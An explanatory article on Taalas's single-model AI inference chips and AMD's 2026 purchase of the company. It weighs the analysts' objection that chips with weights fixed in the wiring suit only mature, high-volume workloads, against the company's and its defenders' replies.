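# The flexibility objection to Taalas's single-model AI chips

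## How Taalas's chips work and what AMD bought

Taalas, founded in Toronto in 2023, makes chips for running AI models. Each chip runs only one model, because the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) are built into the chip's circuitry. Most AI services run on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable processors that load weights into memory and can run any model that fits there. In August 2026, the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas.

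Analysts responded to the news by objecting that the chips are inflexible. They argued that fixed-model chips suit only mature, high-volume workloads, because models change often and a finished chip can't be switched to a new one. The strength of this objection depends on how long buyers keep a model in service, how quickly Taalas can make a chip for the next model, how far a finished chip can adapt, and whether the savings cover early replacement. The savings come from how the chip handles memory, which is easiest to understand by first looking at how a GPU generates text.

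### The memory bottleneck in a GPU

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Inference has two phases. During prefill, the processor takes in the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can work on them in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for the whole batch. During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

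A GPU keeps the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. The processor has some much faster memory on its die, but far too little to hold a whole model. So for each decode step, it fetches the weights of the first layer, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the latest token and adds up the products. It then fetches the second layer's weights and applies them to the result, and so on through the model. After the last layer, it has a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, and the process starts again from the first layer. The weights are the same each time, but the GPU has to fetch them again because it has no room to keep them all on the die.

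For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, can read roughly 4.8 terabytes a second from its HBM, so it can read the whole model at most about 300 times a second. With ordinary decoding, this limits a single user to about 300 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic circuits are. Operators partly get around this by serving many users together, so that the GPU can use each weight it reads for all of them. This greatly raises the GPU's total output but does not make any one answer arrive sooner.

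The industry widely recognizes this bottleneck. When AMD announced a joint system with the chip company Cerebras, it assigned prompt processing to its own hardware and "memory-bandwidth-intensive token generation" to Cerebras's. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, attributes the problem to manufacturing. DRAM, the kind of memory inside HBM, is dense and cheap, but factories cannot make processors with a DRAM process, so memory and computation are on separate chips. Much of the cost of an AI server, including the memory stacks, advanced packaging and liquid cooling, comes from dealing with that separation.

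### Weights in the wiring

Taalas puts the two back together by giving up the ability to rewrite the memory. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask. The transistors are at the bottom, and the metal layers above them carry the wiring. In mask ROM, a type of read-only memory used in 1980s game cartridges, the pattern of metal connections determines what each cell contains, and the contents can't be changed once the metal is laid down. The chip-industry site xpu.pub describes Taalas's design as predefined tiles combined with mask-programmed ROM, meaning that the company starts with standard blocks and writes a particular model into them through the wiring.

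Taalas puts the arithmetic circuits at the memory cells. Bajic told The Next Platform (2026) that the design can store four bits of a weight and do the associated multiplication "with a single transistor", but he didn't disclose the details of the circuit. One possible design relies on a four-bit weight having only sixteen possible values. A shared circuit could compute all sixteen products of an incoming number once, and each cell would then only need to connect to the right one. SRAM, the ordinary on-chip memory, needs six transistors for every bit, so 8 billion four-bit weights would take 192 billion transistors in SRAM, against 8 billion in Bajic's scheme. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* points out that Groq and Cerebras, two rivals that also avoid HBM, keep their weights in SRAM. Their memory can be rewritten but takes up more silicon.

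A Taalas chip therefore fetches no weights during a decode step. The numbers for the latest token enter the first layer's circuits, are combined with the weights there, and pass to the second layer. Some data changes as the answer grows, mainly the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. According to the trade site AnySilicon, the chip holds this cache in SRAM, along with a limited set of additional weights, and uses no HBM or other external DRAM.

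This arrangement limits how much text the chip can handle at once, which the speed figures do not reflect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KV cache takes about 128 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. Taalas's first chip has 53 billion transistors, and even if all of them were used for SRAM, they would hold the cache for fewer than 8,500 tokens, while the model can handle 128,000. Storing the cache at lower precision would make room for somewhat more tokens, but a chip of this kind is still better suited to short exchanges than to long documents.

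### HC1, the first chip

Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, and the company calls it a technology demonstrator. TSMC makes it on a 6-nanometre process, several generations behind the newest. At 815 square millimetres, the chip is close to the largest that standard lithography machines can print in one exposure. Taalas says it generates just over 17,000 tokens a second per user. Futurum puts its power draw at about 200 watts, and Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server. Bajic said that the company chose this model because it is small and openly available, which kept the logistics simple, and that a team of 24 had brought the product out for $30 million.

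The model is small partly because HC1 has room for only 8 billion weights. Bajic told The Next Platform that the next generation, HC2, would hold up to 20 billion, and that even models with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would need fifty chips, so his estimate fits models at the low end of that range. Each of the fifty chips would carry a different part of the model and need its own wiring pattern.

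When Taalas unveiled HC1 in February 2026, it published a chart of speeds on Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt and an answer of about 1,000 tokens each. The chart covered two Nvidia GPUs, the H200 and the newer B200, and the services of Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras. Taalas claimed 73 times the H200's speed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), which implies that the H200 produced about 230 tokens a second. *Taalas HC1*, from the language-model newsletter The Kaitchup, gives per-user figures on the same model for the two best-known specialist rivals.

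| Hardware | Tokens per second, one user | Time for a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | 0.06 seconds |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| Groq | about 600 | 1.7 seconds |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 (implied) | 4.3 seconds |

Taalas measured the speeds of its own chip and the B200 for its chart, but it took the numbers for Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, and credited the H200 number to an Nvidia baseline. ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips* is therefore slightly wrong to treat all the figures as Taalas's own measurements. A more serious problem is that the chart compares speed per user, the measure on which a GPU does worst, since a GPU justifies its price by serving many users at once. A buyer who cares about cost wants to know each machine's total output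 per dollar and per watt, which the chart doesn't show.

Taalas's claims about cost and power are less clear, because Bajic didn't name the rival he had in mind. He wrote that HC1 is nearly ten times faster than "the current state of the art", costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) takes all three ratios as comparisons with Cerebras, while SiliconANGLE says the tenfold power saving is relative to the H200. CNX Software's reading is more likely. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so a 200-watt chip would use between a quarter and a third of its power, not a tenth, and the claimed speed advantage roughly matches the gap to Cerebras in the table. None of the three accounts breaks down the build cost.

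HC1 also runs a less precise copy of the model than its competitors may be running. To fit the weights onto one die, Taalas rounded them heavily (quantisation). It stored them in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which can take 8 and 64 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. This does not quite match Bajic's remark about four bits per transistor, though a four-bit cell could hold a 3-bit weight and two such cells could hold a 6-bit one. Bajic conceded that the rounding causes "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks" but gave no figure, so a buyer cannot tell from his account how much worse the chip's answers are than the original model's. He said Taalas used a custom 3-bit format because the industry had not yet settled on standard low-precision formats when the design work began. HC2 is to use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers, which he expects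 to deal with the problem.

Rounding also affects the speed comparison, because it makes GPUs faster too. The implied 230 tokens a second for the H200 is just under the ceiling of 300 calculated above for 16-bit weights, which suggests that the baseline was the full-size model. With 4-bit weights, the H200 would read a quarter as much data, raising its ceiling to 1,200. HC1 would still be at least fourteen times faster for a single user. So the headline ratio is probably inflated somewhat by an uneven comparison, but most of the advantage is real.

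Anyone can get a feel for the speed by using ChatJimmy, a chatbot Taalas put online. Taalas also offers a service that lets developers send requests from their own programs. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) decided against posting a video of the demo because it was so fast that it "would look more like a screenshot". The demo is good evidence that the chip exists and performs roughly as Taalas claims for one user. It provides little evidence about the quality of the answers, because Llama 3.1 8B was a modest model even before the rounding.

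### The purchase

AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had signed a definitive agreement to acquire Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. AMD (2026) gave no price, but said it would bring the technology into its accelerator roadmap and develop systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs. The deal closed on 17 November, according to an AMD statement cited in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). By then AMD had valued the transaction in its November quarterly report at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to about $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (Webrazzi, 2026) gives the same total. AMD therefore pays at least about $1.5 billion for a company whose only publicly described product at the time of the announcement was a demonstrator. Futurum's analysts think AMD was paying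 for the engineers and their fast design process as much as for the chip.

AMD now owns a way of making very fast chips that cannot switch to a new model. A GPU operator can move to a newer model by loading new weights into the same machines, but with Taalas's hardware, as ServeTheHome observes, the operator has to change the chips. Taalas has made this easier. It says that a new model alters only two of the chip's hundred-odd layers and takes about two months to turn into a design, and that small add-on weights can adjust a model's behaviour on a chip already in use. The 8 billion weights in the metal stay fixed, however, so an HC1 built with one Llama model can never run that model's successor. Meta released the Llama model used in HC1 in July 2024, nineteen months before Taalas unveiled the chip.

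## The analysts' objection: suitable only for mature, high-volume work

Charlie Dai, a principal analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the trade publication Network World that "the biggest risk is inflexibility". According to Spheron, a GPU rental company, he meant that a buyer who must swap hardware to change tasks faces extra cost, governance work, capacity planning and dependence on a supplier. Calling inflexibility the biggest risk falls short of advising against a purchase.

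Spheron also quotes Amit Kumar Jena of the consultancy Kanerika, who said that companies adopting these chips are "effectively buying a chip and a model together". Manoj Chandra Jha of Nord-IQ Research said that if the model becomes obsolete early, the chip loses its value too, so a buyer should plan for "one shorter-lived asset rather than two independently amortized ones".

Amortising a purchase means spreading its cost over the years of expected use. Suppose a company pays $300,000 for a server and expects to use it for five years, at a cost of $60,000 a year. If the server runs only one model and the company drops that model after eighteen months, the server has cost $200,000 a year. The owner of a GPU server would load the new model and still spread the cost over five years. Spheron has a commercial reason to stress this difference, but the arithmetic is sound. The single-model server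 is still worth buying if it saves more than $200,000 a year.

Dai is concerned about changing tasks, and Jha is concerned about time. Dai's objection is weaker for language-model chips than for most other specialised hardware, because one model can do many jobs. A company could use the same Llama chip to sort emails in the morning and summarise complaints in the afternoon by changing the prompt. The objection is stronger when the jobs need different models, such as one for speech and another for text. Jha's objection applies even to a company that has only one job for the chip.

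A Russian trade report, Открытые системы's *В AMD намерены ускорить и удешевить логические выводы* (2026), cites unnamed experts on which workloads suit a fixed-model chip. They expect the chips to serve only a small part of corporate AI, mainly mature, predictable, large-scale tasks such as customer service automation, fraud detection and industrial machine vision. They expect companies to keep preferring GPUs for everything else.

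The market research firm TrendForce (2026) had reached much the same view in June, two months before the deal. It expects GPUs to keep dominating training and any setting where a company runs several models, while specialised chips take over some mature, predictable inference. TrendForce is fairly optimistic about the specialised chips, noting that hard-coded ones can run in standard air-cooled racks, which should make them attractive to cloud providers.

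AMD's management doesn't seem to disagree. *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026) reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July that no single kind of chip suits every purpose, but that she expected GPUs to keep most of the market because they can support new models. David Harold, writing for Jon Peddie Research, reads AMD's purchase of Taalas as a sign that it expects customers to use a mixture of hardware for inference.

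The size of the suitable market remains in dispute. ServeTheHome considers the chips most attractive for "stable, high-volume inference" and adds that AMD sees this as the fastest-growing part of the AI market. If so, being suitable only for such work would be a much less serious limitation. However, AMD's announcement refers to "real-time, high-volume applications", whose operators can still change models every few months, so growth in inference as a whole is poor evidence that the stable part is growing.

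### The objection as an argument

The analysts' remarks fit together as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fixed-model chip loses most of its use when its owner replaces the model.
2. Buyers replace their models often.
3. A replacement chip comes too late or costs too much.
4. So a fixed-model chip pays for itself only where the model is stable and demand is heavy.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. HotHardware's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* bluntly describes the trade-off as "zero flexibility". XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* is more careful, because settings loaded at startup can let the chip run later versions derived from the same model. The owner may also find other work for an old model. One that no longer writes well enough for customers might still be good enough to route their emails.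 The premise should therefore say "most of its use", not "all".

The second premise concerns how often buyers switch models, which is easy to confuse with how often developers release them. Futurum reports that sceptics asked whether a single-model chip could survive "model churn", a phrase that covers both. When a developer releases a better model, buyers do not have to adopt it, and the old chip still works as before. The chip becomes obsolete when its owner decides that the new model is worth switching to. Obsolescence risk, the chance that this happens before the chip has paid for itself, therefore depends on how long buyers keep a model in service.

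Without the third premise, frequent replacement would do little harm, because a company could buy a cheap new chip whenever it wanted a new model. Taalas's main answer to its critics addresses this premise. It says it has to change only two of the chip's layers for a new model and can have the model in silicon about two months after receiving it. Открытые системы objects that this helps only with chips that have not yet left the factory. Customers would have to plan hardware replacements over weeks or months, and might have to make a capital purchase where they used to install a software update. The premise also holds if replacement is either slow or expensive. A fast factory shortens the wait, and reusing most of the masks lowers the cost of the next design, but neither recovers what the customer paid for the old chips.

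Of the two conditions in the conclusion, "mature" addresses the second premise. A workload is mature here when the company knows what it wants done and its present model does it well enough that a better one would add little. Maturity depends less on the model's age than on how much the results could still improve. A company with a mature workload has no strong reason to switch models, so the chip has time to earn back its price.

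High volume matters because the manufacturer pays a one-off cost for each model's design, masks and testing. If that cost were $10 million, the manufacturer would have to recover $100,000 per chip on a run of 100, but only $1,000 per chip on a run of 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and Taalas's real costs may be quite different. Volume also matters after the sale. When requests for one model fall at night, an operator can run another model on a GPU, but a fixed-model chip has to wait for more requests for the same model.

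Both conditions are necessary. A law firm that runs a few hundred contracts a month through the same model has a stable workload, but its chip would be idle nearly all the time. The operator of a popular consumer chatbot has enough traffic, but may want a new model before the chips have paid for themselves.

Many small customers could together supply the volume these chips need. Everyone who buys chips for a given model shares the one-off cost, so a small company that bought one of 10,000 identical chips would bear very little of it. Each owner bears the cost of its own chips' idle time, but a cloud provider could reduce that cost by buying the chips and pooling demand from many customers. Those customers would all have to settle on the same model and stay with it, which is harder to arrange than one company's commitment to its own workload.

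A chip this fast also needs much more work to keep it busy than "high volume" might suggest. Enterprise DNA (2026), a data-training company, suggests that dedicated chips begin to make financial sense for a voice system that handles thousands of calls a day on a single model. Suppose the system takes 5,000 calls a day and writes 2,000 tokens in each, or 10 million tokens in total. At 17,000 tokens a second, one HC1 would produce them in about ten minutes, and in a full day it could write almost 1.5 billion. The system's operator might still pay for quick replies, since callers dislike pauses, but could hardly justify the chip by volume alone.

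### The stronger version

XPU.pub goes further than the analysts. It argues that models evolve so quickly that the gains from wiring them into hardware "aren't worth the obsolescence risk". It makes an exception for embedded systems, such as those in cars or household appliances, and for other systems that rarely receive updates, provided they need low power, low cost or high speed. It remains sceptical about general computing, though it says a customer's endorsement would help.

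The two versions disagree about data centres. On the moderate view, a bank that has run the same fraud-detection model for years, on millions of transactions a day, is a good customer for a fixed-model chip. On XPU.pub's view, the bank might qualify as a rarely updated system, but general-purpose servers are presumed unsuitable until a customer vouches for the approach. The two versions also treat volume differently. A talking toy produces very few tokens, so it would look like a poor candidate if volume meant traffic. But a manufacturer that sold a million toys would spread the one-off cost over a million chips, and nobody expects to upgrade the processor in a toy. HC1 draws about 200 watts, too much for a toy, so the embedded market that XPU.pub accepts would need smaller models on smaller chips than Taalas has demonstrated.

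XPU.pub's own analysis gives some reason to doubt its verdict. It suggests that one chip could serve for about a year, running the minor releases that follow a major lab's annual new model. It concedes that this sounds wasteful but says the approach may still be more economical, since a single chip can replace several GPUs. If so, the savings have to be weighed against the cost of frequent replacement, and the result will vary by workload. XPU.pub doesn't make that comparison, so its general verdict rests mainly on an impression of how fast models change.

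XPU.pub acknowledges that customers may already be interested but want the backing of a company like AMD before they commit. AMD completed the purchase in November, so they now have that backing. Large data-centre orders would considerably weaken XPU.pub's position, while a long silence from customers would support it.

The moderate version is easier to defend because it is narrower. Its supporters can accept that some companies keep a model for years and argue only that the others should stay with GPUs. Defending the stronger version requires showing that replacement is too frequent and too expensive across nearly all of general computing, including work that its owners don't want to change.

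### Three workloads

Document classification passes the analysts' test of being mature, high-volume work. An insurer, for example, might use a language model to sort incoming letters into forty categories. The categories seldom change, and when they do, staff can edit the prompt. If the model already sorts 98 letters in 100 correctly, a newer one can improve on only the remaining two. A large insurer, or a service that sorts post for many companies, may also have enough letters to keep a chip busy.

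However, the insurer would gain less from the chip than the headline speeds suggest. The model reads a whole letter and writes a single label, so nearly all the work is prefill, which a GPU already handles efficiently, while Taalas's largest claimed advantage is in decode. The insurer would have to justify the purchase on power and price, and would need another machine for any document too long for the chip's memory. Meeting both of the analysts' conditions therefore does not guarantee that a fixed-model chip is the better buy.

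Call transcription passes too, if the buyer is large enough. The task hardly changes from year to year, and a company can measure the error rate and decide that it is low enough. Transcription would need its own chip, because the Llama model in HC1 works only with text. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 200 tokens, so a speech chip as fast as HC1 could keep up with about 5,000 conversations at once. A call centre with 500 staff would leave nine-tenths of that capacity unused, so the natural buyer is a telephone company or a transcription service with many clients. Speed for a single user has little value here, since a live transcript cannot run ahead of the speaker, so the saving has to come from handling thousands of calls on one chip.

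A coding assistant has the opposite profile. It writes long answers while a programmer waits, so it would benefit greatly from faster decode, and a large software company generates plenty of traffic. But it fails the analysts' test because the work is far from mature. New models can fix faults and complete projects that earlier ones couldn't, and programmers soon notice when colleagues elsewhere have a better tool. A company tied to last year's model would get fast but weaker answers. The strongest coding models are also much too large for one chip of HC1's size, so the company would have to replace a whole set of chips each time it switched models.

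Autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a line as the programmer types, might suit a fixed-model chip. It can work with a small model and a short stretch of code, and it needs to be fast because a late suggestion is useless. Programmers also expect less of it than of an assistant that has to plan and carry out a whole change. A company could reasonably put autocomplete on a fixed-model chip and keep the assistant on GPUs.

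## The case for building chips around one model

Taalas has never denied that its chips are inflexible. Ljubisa Bajic was already defending the trade-off in March 2024, almost two years before the company had a product. EDACafe (2024) quotes him as saying that the way forward was "casting intelligence directly into silicon" instead of simulating it on general-purpose computers. Taalas then hoped for a thousandfold improvement in the cost of AI. The ten- to twentyfold gains it later claimed for HC1 are far smaller but would still justify giving up flexibility.

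Bajic points out that specialised hardware has repeatedly beaten general-purpose hardware on important tasks in the history of computing. He wants to take specialisation to its limit, with a separate chip for each model. Video, which he worked on early in his career, is a good test of the argument. Phones and televisions have dedicated circuits for decoding video, which use much less power than software would. Those circuits stay useful because video formats last a long time. H.264, which dates from 2003, is still widely used. So specialisation has worked where the task stays the same, and the analysts doubt that AI models stay the same for long enough.

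The founders answer in part that an owner can change the task without changing the model. Taalas sums up its approach in the slogan "The Model is The Computer", with human languages as the software. On this view, the weights are like a processor's circuits and the prompt is the program, and running a new program doesn't require rewiring the processor. The comparison works well for an owner who wants the same model to do a different job, but a prompt can't give a model abilities it lacks, so an owner who needs better reasoning will need another model.

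### How long customers must commit

Bajic said on the technology talk show TBPN in February 2026 that the economics work if customers keep the same model for roughly three months or more, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026). The summary misspells his name and gives no calculation, so the figure is best taken as approximate. Bajic argued that many customers already keep models at least that long. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, still had substantial commercial use, and users complained when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

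The GPT-3.5 example is more useful than the GPT-4o one because it concerns businesses that kept paying for an old model when they could have switched. The complaints about GPT-4o show that people can become attached to a model, but OpenAI withdrew it anyway. The company that runs a model decides how long it stays in service. A customer with its own fixed-model chips would be better protected, since nobody else could withdraw the model.

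Three months is a very short time for a chip to pay for itself. A buyer would need to save at least a third of the chip's price every month, and Taalas had published no price when Bajic gave the three-month figure. However, customers don't have to buy the chips. Taalas planned to attract them first through its online service, and to approach the largest cloud companies once it had shown how quickly it could produce new chips. Customers of the service can try a fixed-model chip more easily because they pay for tokens and can leave at any time, but this moves the obsolescence risk to Taalas, which is left with the chips if they leave after two months.

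The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) argues that major model releases are becoming less frequent and users are growing attached to their models, so it may make sense to order hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips for one model. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told the site that training a model costs a hundred times as much as ordering custom chips for it in reasonable volumes. For a developer that has spent $1 billion on training, the chips would add about $10 million.

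Kharya's comparison is most persuasive for developers that serve their own models. They can compare the cost of the chips with their training budget, and they decide when to retire each model. A company that downloads an open model has no training bill, so it would compare the price of the chips with the price of running the same model on GPUs.

### AMD's case for mixed hardware

AMD makes a more modest claim than Taalas's founders. In the July remarks that 권 reports, Lisa Su said she expected GPUs to keep most of the market. When AMD (2026) announced the purchase in August, Vamsi Boppana, who heads its AI group, said the company wanted to give customers "the flexibility to deploy the right compute solutions for every AI workload". This flexibility comes from having several kinds of machine. A customer could run its changing workloads on GPUs and move a workload to a fixed-model chip only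 when it expected to keep the model.

Su can expect GPUs to dominate and still think Taalas is worth buying, because even a small share of the AI accelerator market may be worth a great deal. In July, AMD (2026) forecast that annual sales of AI accelerators for data centres would grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. One per cent of that would be $14 billion a year, nearly five times the maximum AMD will pay for Taalas. AMD sells accelerators and has an interest in a high forecast, but even a market half that size would have room for a profitable niche.

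### How a GPU and a fixed-model chip could share a request

AMD hasn't said how its planned systems will divide the work between Instinct GPUs and Taalas's chips. The closest guide is the system that AMD (2026) and Cerebras announced in July, which gives prefill to AMD's GPUs and decode to Cerebras's hardware. The industry calls this disaggregated inference. If a Taalas chip took the place of Cerebras's hardware, the system would handle a request as follows:

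1. The GPU receives the prompt and runs prefill, building up the KV cache for the whole prompt.
2. At the end of prefill, the GPU has the probabilities for the first token of the answer, and software picks one.
3. The GPU sends the KV cache and the first token to the fixed-model chip, which stores the cache in its SRAM.
4. The fixed-model chip passes the token through its layers, combines it with the cached results and produces the next token. It adds the new intermediate results to the cache and repeats the process.
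5. When the model produces the token that marks the end of an answer, the chip clears the cache and starts on another request.

The transfer in the third step can be quick. A 1,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B produces a cache of about 128 megabytes at 16-bit precision. A 50-gigabyte-per-second link would move it in under three milliseconds, while HC1 takes about 60 milliseconds to write a 1,000-token answer. The GPU would also handle prefill, where Taalas's design has less of an advantage. But the whole cache still has to fit in the fixed-model chip's SRAM, so the GPU can't help with very long documents.

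The GPU and the fixed-model chip have to run the same model, because a different model can't use the cached numbers. An operator therefore can't prefill with a new model on the GPU and decode with the old one on the fixed-model chip. When it changes models, it has to load the new weights into the GPU and run both phases there. The service continues, though more slowly, and the old chips sit idle unless the operator has another use for the old model. An operator that had bought only enough GPUs for prefill would also be short of capacity until replacement chips arrived.

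Harold describes another way to divide the work, which he credits to the Chinese industry commentator Yao Jinxin. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Yao suggests putting the experts on Taalas-style hardware, while a programmable chip such as a GPU handles the KV cache and everything else that changes. The cache could then be stored in the GPU's much larger memory, which would remove the limit on long documents.

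This arrangement would be somewhat slower, because data would have to cross between the chips twice in every layer for every token. If each crossing took two microseconds, a 60-layer model would spend 240 microseconds per token on transfers alone, which would limit it to about 4,000 tokens a second. That is still very fast. But a new model would usually come with new expert weights, so the operator would have the same replacement problem. Harold expects the eventual split to be different but thinks the principle is sound.

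### Groq and Cerebras as reloadable alternatives

Nvidia also struck a deal worth about $20 billion for Groq's fast-inference technology in December 2025, and has since launched a chip dedicated to inference. The two leading GPU makers are now both investing in specialised inference hardware, which lends substantial support to AMD's view that no single chip suits all work.

However, neither deal is evidence for fixing the weights in hardware, because Groq's and Cerebras's chips both keep them in rewritable memory. Cerebras's hardware can run any compatible model, as the newsletter aicentral points out.

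AMD and Cerebras expect their joint system to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras's hardware alone. The estimate comes from the companies' own modelling with Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion weights. Because it measures the gain from adding GPUs to Cerebras hardware, it is of little use to a GPU owner considering adding a decode chip.

The partnership means Taalas's chips have to compete with a reloadable decode chip as well as with GPUs. On Llama 3.1 8B, HC1 is about nine times as fast as Cerebras for a single user. Some buyers will find Cerebras's 2,000 tokens a second fast enough and have no reason to give up reloading for 17,000. If Taalas's claims about cost and power hold up in production, others may still choose the fixed-model chip because it is cheaper to build and run.

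### The analysts who defend the purchase

Harold mainly argues that the objection weakens once the chip is part of a larger system. As an independent company, Taalas had to pick the right model, find enough customers for it and hope it would still matter when the chips arrived. AMD can sell GPUs for most of a customer's work and offer fixed-model chips for the part that is stable and important. Harold thinks a large cloud company would be more comfortable buying such a system than single-model chips alone.

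He is probably right about how customers would feel, because the mixture limits what they can lose. Suppose a cloud company spends $90 million on GPUs and $10 million on fixed-model chips. If the model becomes obsolete early, the company loses at most a tenth of its investment. But it still has to ask whether the $10 million would have been better spent on more GPUs, and owning the other $90 million of GPUs doesn't change the answer.

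Harold also expects software agents to increase the demand for speed. An H200's implied speed of 230 tokens a second is already faster than a person can read, so a faster chip adds little to an ordinary chat. But an agent doesn't have to wait for a reader. To write 50 passages of 1,000 tokens, one after another, it would need more than three and a half minutes on the H200 and about three seconds on HC1. However, agents often work with long histories, which take up cache, and their users have good reason to want the newest models. The work that gains most from the speed may therefore change too often for the chip.

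Futurum defends the purchase on different grounds, arguing that Taalas's design process is worth more than its first chip. Taalas has automated the work of turning trained weights into a chip design ready to manufacture. Futurum expects demand for specialised chips to rise as AI workloads split into markets large enough to pay for their own hardware and AI tools make chips cheaper to design. AMD has already worked with Meta on a GPU tuned to Meta's workloads. Futurum thinks Taalas's engineers could do similar work for other customers by deciding which operations to fix in hardware and which to leave programmable.

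heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* took this view of Taalas before the purchase, when HC1 came out, describing a fast, automated design process as the company's actual goal. Futurum, which sells research and advice to technology companies, including some in its article, doesn't assume that AMD will continue the HC1 line in its present form. It suggests that the process might produce a completely hard-wired chip or only a customised section of a GPU. If AMD chose the GPU and left the weights loadable, the purchase could succeed even if the analysts were right about fixed-model chips.

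### Google's Gemini chip

Google looks like an ideal customer for a fixed-model chip because it develops the Gemini models, serves them to an enormous number of users and decides when to replace them. According to The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*, the company is working on a server chip, informally called Frozen v2, that would have Gemini's blueprint built in. Employees on the project expect it to produce six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPU, Google's in-house AI chip.

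The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* says the chip would fix at least part of Gemini's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and operations, but Google could still load new weights. An earlier design by Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, would have fixed the weights too. Google reportedly dropped it because the chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and become outdated too quickly.

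If the report is accurate, it is evidence for specialised chips and against fixed weights. Google had the volume and the control over its own releases that most buyers lack, and still rejected Dean's design for the reason the analysts give. The decision is weaker evidence against fixing the weights of small models in stable jobs, since Gemini competes at the frontier and Google has to keep improving it. Google's timetable may also have mattered. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* gives 2028 as the earliest date for deployment, and weights chosen years in advance would be old before the chip entered service. Taalas says it can turn a model into a chip in two months.

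The projected efficiency is a bigger problem for Taalas. A gain of six to ten times is close to the tenfold power saving that Taalas claims for HC1, although the two companies are comparing their chips with different hardware. If Google can achieve that gain with loadable weights, fixing the weights as well may add too little to justify the loss of flexibility. Google has not confirmed the project, and it reportedly sees the chip partly as a trial run, to be made in smaller volumes than its TPUs.

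### Which premises the arguments deny

Bajic's three-month figure counters the premise that buyers replace their models too often. Owners could change models every year, which is frequent for most hardware, and still keep each one four times as long as he thinks necessary. The two-month design process and Kharya's comparison with training costs address the premise that replacement is too slow or too expensive. Futurum also relies on the two-month design process, but its argument doesn't require AMD to keep making fixed-model chips.

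AMD and Harold largely accept the analysts' conclusion that fixed-model chips suit stable work, but reply that such work is worth serving alongside everything else. None of the chip's defenders denies that it loses most of its use when its owner changes models. A split system makes the change less disruptive, because the GPUs can keep the service running, but whoever owns the old chips, whether the customer, a cloud provider or AMD, still bears their cost. The owner must also either pay for spare GPUs to cover the changeover or let the service slow down until the new chips arrive.

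## How long a model stays in use

The analysts' second premise is that buyers replace their models often. This concerns a model's service life, which is how long a buyer keeps it in production. Service life can differ widely from the time between new releases and from how long a developer keeps serving a model. A company might skip three successors in a year, or drop a model long before its developer retires it.

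Bajic's threshold of about three months gives the premise a rough test.

### Release cadence

Major AI companies were releasing about two models every three days by August 2026, according to *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, a blog post by the technology investor Tunguz (2026). That count includes models of every size and price, so it is a poor guide to how soon a particular model gets a direct successor. For example, the median gap between releases in Anthropic's closed Claude family was 33 days in 2025 and 2026, based on dates listed by endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support. For Sonnet alone, the middle of the Claude range, the median was 130 days.

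| Family | Main releases | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (closed) | 3.7, Feb 2025; 4, May 2025; 4.5, Sep 2025; 4.6, Feb 2026; 5, Jun 2026; 5.5, Sep 2026 | 130 days |
| Claude Opus (closed) | 4, May 2025; 4.1, Aug 2025; 4.5, Nov 2025; 4.6, Feb 2026; 4.7, Apr 2026; 4.8, May 2026; 5, Jul 2026; 5.5, Sep 2026 | 70 days |
| DeepSeek (open weights) | R1, Jan 2025; V3-0324, Mar 2025; R1-0528, May 2025; V3.1, Aug 2025; V3.2, Dec 2025 | about 75 days |
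| Kimi (open weights) | K2, Jul 2025; K2-0905, Sep 2025; K2 Thinking, Nov 2025; K2.5, Jan 2026 | about 60 days |

The DeepSeek and Kimi rows stop at January 2026 and leave out experimental versions. Both families have released newer models since.

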